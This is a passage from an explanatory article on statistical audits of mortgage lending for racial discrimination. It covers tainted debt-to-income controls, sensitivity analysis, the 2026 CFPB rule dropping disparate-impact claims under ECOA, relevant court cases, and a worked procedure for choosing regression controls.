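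Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate upper and lower bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects of a protected trait. The analyst chooses a number, Γ, for how strong hidden factors may be. Γ = 1 means there are none, so the bounds meet at a single estimate. If half the applicants belong to each group, Γ = 2 means a hidden trait could be up to a third more or less common in one group than among all applicants with the same background. Schröder and colleagues also use the bounds to train models that limit worst-case unfairness, and tried the method on predictions of prison sentences.

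Neither method deals with the collider problem in a lending audit, because neither allows for hidden factors that link a mediator to the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues consider hidden factors that link one feature to another. Schröder and colleagues allow those that link the protected trait to the decision, to a mediator or to background characteristics. In the invented data, job stability has no connection with race, so the analyst could truthfully set Γ to 1. The bounds on the direct effect would then meet at 2.5 points, although the true effect is 10.

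### When the lender changed DTI

A tainted DTI needs a different correction, because no information is missing from the regression. The auditor has to move part of the gap from the explained portion to the lender's account:

amount to move = lender's share of the DTI gap × DTI gap × effect of DTI on denial

In the linear case, debt-to-income ratio (DTI) accounts for p × c of the denial gap. So if the lender created only some of the difference in DTI, it is responsible for the same fraction of p × c.

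In the New York data, Black applicants had an average DTI of 39.1%, compared with 36.2% for White applicants, a difference of 2.9 points. In Rajamanickam's split, DTI accounts for 2.4 points of the denial gap, or about 0.83 points for each point of difference in DTI. His figure is unreliable, but it can illustrate the correction.

| Share of the DTI gap that lenders created | Amount to move | Direct effect plus amount moved |
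|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 1.9 points |
| A quarter | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Half | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| All | 2.4 points | 4.3 points |

If lenders created half of the DTI gap, then 1.2 points of denials that the study counts as explained by DTI were discriminatory. To create that much of the gap only by ignoring income, lenders would have had to leave out nearly 4% of Black applicants' income, or roughly $5,500 a year at the average recorded income of $143,600. The national survey of borrowers showed no sign of such an omission among people who got loans.

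The auditor can combine this correction with the one for a hidden common cause. If half of DTI's apparent effect is spurious, the New York direct effect rises by 1.2 points to 3.1, and DTI's real contribution falls to 1.2 points. If lenders also created half of the DTI gap, they are responsible for another 0.6 points, for a total of 3.7. If they created the whole gap, the total is 4.3 points regardless of how much of DTI's apparent effect is spurious.

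Average DTI can be misleading when a lender has a sharp limit. Adding 5 points to the DTIs of 100 out of 1,000 applicants raises the average by half a point, and so does adding half a point to everyone's. But if those 100 applicants were just under a 45% limit, the lender would deny all of them in the first case and perhaps only a few people in the second. The auditor should then use the share of applicants above the limit instead. In the original overtime example, the lender created the whole 10-point difference in that share, and being above the limit raised the denial rate by 100 points. The correction is 1 × 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, which is exactly right.

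The correction also assumes that underwriters respond to an inflated DTI as they would to any other. If supervisors catch some of the errors and approve the loans, the true amount is smaller. The lender's share of the DTI gap can exceed 100%. If Black applicants' true DTIs were a point lower than White applicants' and the lender's staff recorded them as a point higher, the staff added 2 points to produce a 1-point gap, so the lender's share is 200%.

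An auditor can also reveal the effect of a false DTI by setting a bound on errors in estimated risk. In the overtime example, a model using only recorded DTI overestimated the risk of the 100 wronged applicants by 10 points and underestimated the risk of the 200 applicants who really were above the limit by 5. The average error across all 2,000 applicants was 1 point. The risk-adjusted gap was zero, but an auditor who allowed for an average error of 1 point would get a range for the gap that reached at least 10 points.

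The right share of the DTI gap also depends on which cause the auditor is studying. It is zero if the auditor is studying only an underwriter who receives finished files, and it could be close to 100% for the effect of race over a lifetime. If lenders had created half of the gap, the same New York figures would give 1.9 points for underwriters alone, 3.1 for whole lenders and up to 4.3 for race over a lifetime.

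### Finding plausible values

All these calculations need at least one number that the loan data don't contain. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that data alone cannot even disprove the assumption that omitted-variable bias is zero. An auditor can use observed variables as a benchmark, but *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the bias from observed variables need not be a good guide to the bias from unobserved ones. The factors missing from HMDA data may each matter less than credit score or DTI, but their effects can add up.

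Auditors can also define the strength of a missing factor relative to an observed one in more than one way, and each definition leads to a different robustness check. In the invented data on 2,000 applicants, a high DTI raised the denial rate by 20 points and was 30 points more common among Black applicants, which produced 6 points of the gap. Suppose a missing factor is a third as strong as DTI. If that means it explains a third as much variation in both denial and group membership, it would account for about 2 points, enough to erase the remaining gap. If it instead means a third of the effect on denial and a third of the difference between groups, the factor would account for only 6.7 × 0.1 = 0.7 points. A lender and a plaintiff could each choose the definition that suited them, so an auditor should state the definition before seeing the result.

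Reading loan files can replace some of the guesswork, but an auditor needs to read many of them. Suppose she is testing a 2-point gap in denial rates and knows that small reserves raise the denial rate by 20 points. She reads the files of 200 Black applicants and 200 White applicants with the same recorded features, and finds small reserves in 30% and 20% of them, respectively. The 10-point difference is enough to explain the whole gap, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points, so reserves could account for a gap of anywhere from 0.3 to 3.7 points. With 2,000 files from each group and the same percentages, that range would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.5 points.

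## Choosing the controls for each legal question

A lender that ignores overtime pay only for Black applicants and a lender that applies a strict debt limit to everyone can have the same racial gap in denial rates. The first lender has treated people differently because of race, while the second may have broken no law, depending on how well it can justify the limit. An auditor needs different controls for each case, and in 2026 the US government changed its position on the second case.

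### The law in 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex and several other traits in any kind of credit. From 1977, its implementing regulation stated that Congress intended the act to cover the effects of lenders' practices as well as their motives. The CFPB reversed this position in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, which states that ECOA does not authorize disparate impact claims.

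In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action and not only to the actor's state of mind. The bureau's main argument is that ECOA has no such language, and it says the old regulation relied solely on congressional committee reports. It also worries that lenders who fear liability will consider race when they write their policies, or will avoid cheaper and newer methods because they can't predict the effect on each group.

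The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule. Critics replied that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, and that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. They also noted that the act lists whether a violation was intentional as a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. This argument is harder to dismiss than the others because it rests on the text of the act, although "intentional" could also mean that the lender knew it was breaking the law. Supporters of the rule answered that the committee reports came two years after Congress had enacted the key words, and that only one federal appeals court has directly decided the question.

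Courts can reject the bureau's reading of ECOA, because judges now interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer law organisation, points out that a private plaintiff can still bring an impact claim under the act and ask a court to do so. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule, arguing that it conflicts with the act and that the bureau allowed too little time for comments and did not respond to them adequately. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second suit on 29 October, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in that case, so it is describing the law as an advocate.

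The rule has less effect on mortgages than on other credit, because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans and *Inclusive Communities* settled that the Act allows disparate impact claims. HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but a repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's decision. NCLC (2026) objected that HUD had already decided to give priority to cases of intentional discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) concludes that the rule will mostly affect credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit.

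The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against some lenders that are not banks, followed on 7 August. In the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, it said it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims in any context but would continue to bring disparate treatment claims under ECOA.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California legislators had passed a bill by early September that would let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

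| Law | Loans covered | Treatment claims | Impact claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All credit | Yes | No, according to the CFPB, but courts may disagree |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home-related loans | Yes | Yes |
| Federal civil rights statutes (sections 1981 and 1982) | Contracts and property | Yes | No |
| State laws | Varies by state | Yes | In some states |

### What the change means for an audit

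A lender that leaves overtime out of income only for Black applicants is still committing disparate treatment under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, but the standard audit regression hides this by holding DTI fixed. A regulator that looks only for disparate treatment, and uses only that regression, will miss some of it.

A neutral rule can distort DTI in the same way. NCRC, a coalition of community groups that opposed the CFPB's rule, mentioned "grossing up" untaxed income, which means increasing it to make it comparable with pre-tax wages. Suppose an applicant receives $4,000 a month in untaxed disability benefits and pays $2,000 a month on debts. Her DTI is 40% if the lender raises her income by a quarter, to $5,000, and 50% if it never grosses up anyone's income. That policy could at most be disparate impact, because it applies to everyone. If the lender grosses up income for White applicants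 only, it is disparate treatment. Controlling for recorded DTI hides the harm in either case.

NCRC also supported its defence of disparate impact claims with a Black–White denial gap of 2.9 percentage points after controls for credit score, LTV and DTI. This is weak evidence for disparate impact because controlling for DTI removes the effect of a neutral DTI rule. A gap among applicants with equal DTI suggests unequal treatment or missing risk factors instead.

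The FTC's statement makes it easy to err in the opposite direction, by controlling for too much. It quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that supporters of disparate impact assume an institution caused a disparity that really came from outside it. This is a fair warning about raw denial gaps, but an auditor who controls for every recorded feature makes the reverse assumption, that the lender caused none of the differences in those features.

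The bureau's new commentary also keeps an exception for proxies. A neutral criterion can still violate ECOA if a lender designs or applies it intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. Redlining would fall under this exception, so neighbourhood remains a bad control in a test for disparate treatment.

The rule also affects which stage of the lending process an audit should start from. Regulation B used to forbid acts and practices that would discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. Its ban on discouragement now covers only statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of that trait. A lender that returns fewer calls from Black customers is now harder to challenge under Regulation B, but NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act and the civil rights statutes remain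 available. An audit for a Fair Housing Act case should therefore include people who contacted the lender but never applied.

Statistics alone may no longer persuade a federal regulator. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier CFPB memo saying the bureau would not bring redlining or bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. This makes it more useful to find pairs of loan files in which staff counted one applicant's overtime pay but ignored another's.

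### Tainted variables in court and in bank examinations

US courts have dealt with tainted variables mainly in employment cases, where the disputed control is usually a job rank or a performance rating.

In *James v. Stockham Valves & Fittings* (1977), a company defended its lower pay for Black workers with an analysis that controlled for skill level and merit rating. The federal appeals court objected that supervisors' bias could have affected the ratings. If it did, controlling for the ratings would hide discrimination in pay.

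*Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989) reached the opposite result. Women on the faculty said the university had underpaid them, and they argued that academic rank did not belong in the regression because the university controlled promotions. The trial court found no persuasive proof that the university had discriminated in assigning ranks, so it accepted rank as a control, and the appeals court agreed.

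The two decisions are consistent because an employer's control over a variable makes taint possible, and a court then looks for evidence that the variable was tainted. A plaintiff also doesn't have to include every variable the employer can name. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court said that leaving out a variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it.

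An auditor can look for similar evidence by treating DTI as an outcome. She compares Black and White applicants whose pay stubs and debts are alike, and checks whether staff recorded a higher DTI for the Black applicants. If they did, recorded DTI is a tainted control. If they didn't, she has a much better reason to use it, though she still doesn't know what the documents that staff never requested would have shown.

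Federal bank examiners have long known that unequal help from a lender can change an application. A 1994 joint policy statement gave the example of a lender that finds a court judgment on a White couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that the judgment is no longer valid and approves the loan. The lender also finds adverse information on a minority couple's report, but rejects them without asking about it. A regression that controls for the final credit record would count this unequal help as a difference in creditworthiness.

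The agencies' 2009 examination procedures also list warning signs that examiners can find without a regression, such as an unusually high share of withdrawn or incomplete applications from one group, or undocumented exceptions. When examiners do use regression, they generally build the model from the bank's own lending policy, as in the 18 OCC examinations that Dietrich studied. This is a sensible way to test the final decision, but a lending policy may list DTI as a factor and still leave staff considerable freedom in how they calculate it.

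### How lenders test their own models

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders check their models for discrimination. The lenders use different tests for the two legal wrongs.

To prevent disparate treatment, lenders mostly review a model's inputs rather than its decisions. Reviewers look for protected traits, features closely correlated with one, and features with no intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A former regulator described three lists: red features, which models may not use; yellow features, which need more analysis; and green features, which have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Debt-to-income ratio (DTI) would almost certainly be green. This review can keep a lender from using an unsuitable feature, but it can't detect whether staff filled in the values of an approved feature unfairly.

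The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, also get a disparate impact review. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's, normally without controls for loan features. In the first table of invented applicants, the lender approved 83% of Black applicants and 91% of White applicants, so the ratio is 0.83 / 0.91 = 0.91. A rule of thumb from employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But when a lender approves most applicants, large relative differences in denial rates barely change the ratio. In the original overtime example, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, which is above the threshold even though the lender's conduct had doubled the Black denial rate.

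Lenders use loan features later, to justify a disparity. Black and colleagues describe no common rule for when to adjust a raw ratio, and their interviewees complained that regulators had never specified one. One lender compares its model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not make the disparity worse. This resembles risk adjustment but is much cruder. Two models can predict the same average default rate for a group and still reject different people, and past default rates may partly reflect the terms the lender offered.

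Another lender often skips the statistical test. Its lawyer explained that the lender sees little value in testing a model whose inputs are credit data or information normally collected on an application. The lender is assuming that those inputs are sound, so its policy would exempt a model that uses distorted DTIs from the test that might reveal a gap.

When a review finds a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most of those interviewed described removing one feature at a time and retraining. If a lender removed an inflated DTI, the gap might shrink, but predictions would probably get worse too, and the lender would keep the feature. Several firms accept no loss of accuracy. Others train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best. None of these searches would lead the lender to correct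 the inflated DTIs.

The interviews took place before the CFPB's new rule and did not include small lenders. Participants said they worried more about examinations than about lawsuits. Lenders may therefore do less testing now that federal examiners have stopped looking for disparate impact, even though they can still be sued for it in mortgage lending.

### A procedure for choosing controls

The choice of controls is easier to defend if the auditor makes it before she sees how each set changes the gap.

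1. Name the claim and the decision maker. The audit might concern one underwriter's denials, everything the lender's staff did, or a written rule such as a 45% limit on DTI.
2. Decide when the treatment starts. For a treatment claim, this is when the decision maker first perceives the applicant's race. In an online application, it may be when an employee first reads the name.
3. Draw the causal graph. It should include things the data omit, such as cash reserves, job stability and advice from the loan officer. For each recorded figure, the auditor should find out who entered it, who could change it, and what they knew about the applicant.
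4. Classify each feature. She needs to know whether its value was settled before the treatment started, whether the lender influenced it afterwards, and whether it can justify a denial. If it might be tainted, she tests it as an outcome.
5. Replace figures that the lender produced with independently verified ones. The reviewer should not know the applicant's race and should apply the same standard to every file.
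6. Report the gap with several sets of controls, and state which question each one answers. Sensitivity analysis then tests each result.

The fifth step takes the most work. Suppose an applicant's file lists income of $5,000 a month, a proposed mortgage payment of $1,597 at an interest rate of 7%, and other debt payments of $500. The recorded DTI is 42%. Her pay stubs show another $1,000 a month in regular overtime. On the lender's price list that day, the rate for people with her credit score and down payment was 6.5%, which would make the mortgage payment $1,517. Her recalculated DTI is $2,017 / $6,000, or 34%.

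The reviewer wants the figure the lender would have recorded for a White applicant with the same documents, which may differ from the applicant's true finances. If the lender counts overtime only after an applicant has worked it for two years, and actually applies that rule to everyone, the reviewer should leave out the overtime of someone who has worked it for six months. The rule might still be open to a disparate impact claim.

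### Controls for a denial audit

The table applies the procedure to seven features. The first treatment column covers cases in which an underwriter receives figures someone else prepared. If she calculates income herself, her DTI figure comes after the treatment starts, so the second column applies.

| Feature | Treatment by the underwriter | Treatment by the whole lender | Impact of a neutral rule | Total disparity |
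|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTI | Control, as recorded | Control, recalculated | Count only what it predicts about repayment | Leave out |
| Income | Control, as recorded | Control, as documented | Count only what it predicts about repayment | Leave out |
| LTV | Control, as recorded | Control, based on the first loan request | Count only what it predicts about repayment | Leave out |
| Credit score | Control, as recorded | Control, using the first score obtained | Count only what it predicts about repayment | Leave out |
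| AUS recommendation | Control | Leave out, or rerun with corrected figures | Leave out | Leave out |
| Census tract | Leave out, but add as a check for redlining | Leave out, but add as a check for redlining | Leave out unless location predicts losses | Leave out |
| Quoted interest rate | Already reflected in DTI | Leave out, and use a standard rate in DTI | Leave out | Leave out |

Staff advice has not changed the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) in an applicant's first loan request. If an outside appraiser undervalued the house, an auditor testing how the lender treated applicants still uses the low value, unless staff challenged low appraisals only for White applicants.

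A loan officer may be able to influence even the credit score, which seems the safest control because an outside company calculates it. As the 1994 example suggests, the officer can help an applicant correct an error in her credit report and then request a new score, but the first score is free of that influence.

The AUS recommendation has the same weakness. If loan officers change the figures and resubmit White applicants' files until the software approves them, the last recommendation reflects their effort as well as the applicant's finances. Rerunning the software on verified figures solves this in a treatment audit. In an impact audit, the software may be the rule the plaintiff is challenging, so the auditor leaves its recommendation out of the controls.

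For disparate impact, counting only what a feature predicts about repayment means using risk adjustment, with the recalculated DTI in the risk model.

A study of total disparity needs no controls, because it counts unequal access to loans whoever caused it.

### Reporting more than one gap

Suppose a lender denies everyone with a recorded DTI above 45%, and 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply. If staff counted everyone's income the same way, 150 Black applicants and 100 White ones would be above the limit. But staff ignore the overtime of another 50 Black applicants, which pushes them above it too. Underwriters also deny 40 of the remaining 800 Black applicants for no good reason. In total, the lender denies 240 Black applicants and 100 White ones.

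| Controls | Denial gap | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points | Total disparity |
| DTI recalculated from documents | 9 points | Unequal treatment by the whole lender |
| DTI as recorded | 4 points | Unequal treatment of finished files |

The differences between the rows are more informative than any single row, though a plaintiff would be tempted to report only the 14 points and the lender only the 4. The 5-point difference between the second and third rows comes from the 50 applicants whose overtime the staff ignored. The auditor can list those files and compare them with files in which staff counted a White applicant's overtime, which gives a regulator evidence beyond the regression.

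The 5-point difference between the first and second rows comes from the limit itself, because more Black applicants actually have a high DTI. Under the Fair Housing Act, the lender might have to justify the limit by showing that it prevents defaults. Even then, a plaintiff could propose a less discriminatory rule. Suppose 40 of the 150 Black applicants and 20 of the 100 White applicants who are actually above the limit have large cash reserves and would default no more often than people below it. Making an exception for them would reduce the number excluded to 110 Black applicants and 80 White applicants. This would cut the limit's contribution to the gap from 5 points to 3 without raising the default rate.

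The auditor could find the 50 errors by recalculating DTI for only the 300 applicants whose recorded DTI is above the limit, rather than all 2,000. She should also check a sample of approved files, because staff could have counted undocumented overtime for White applicants to keep them under 45%. That would also be unequal treatment, and she would miss it if she reviewed only denials.
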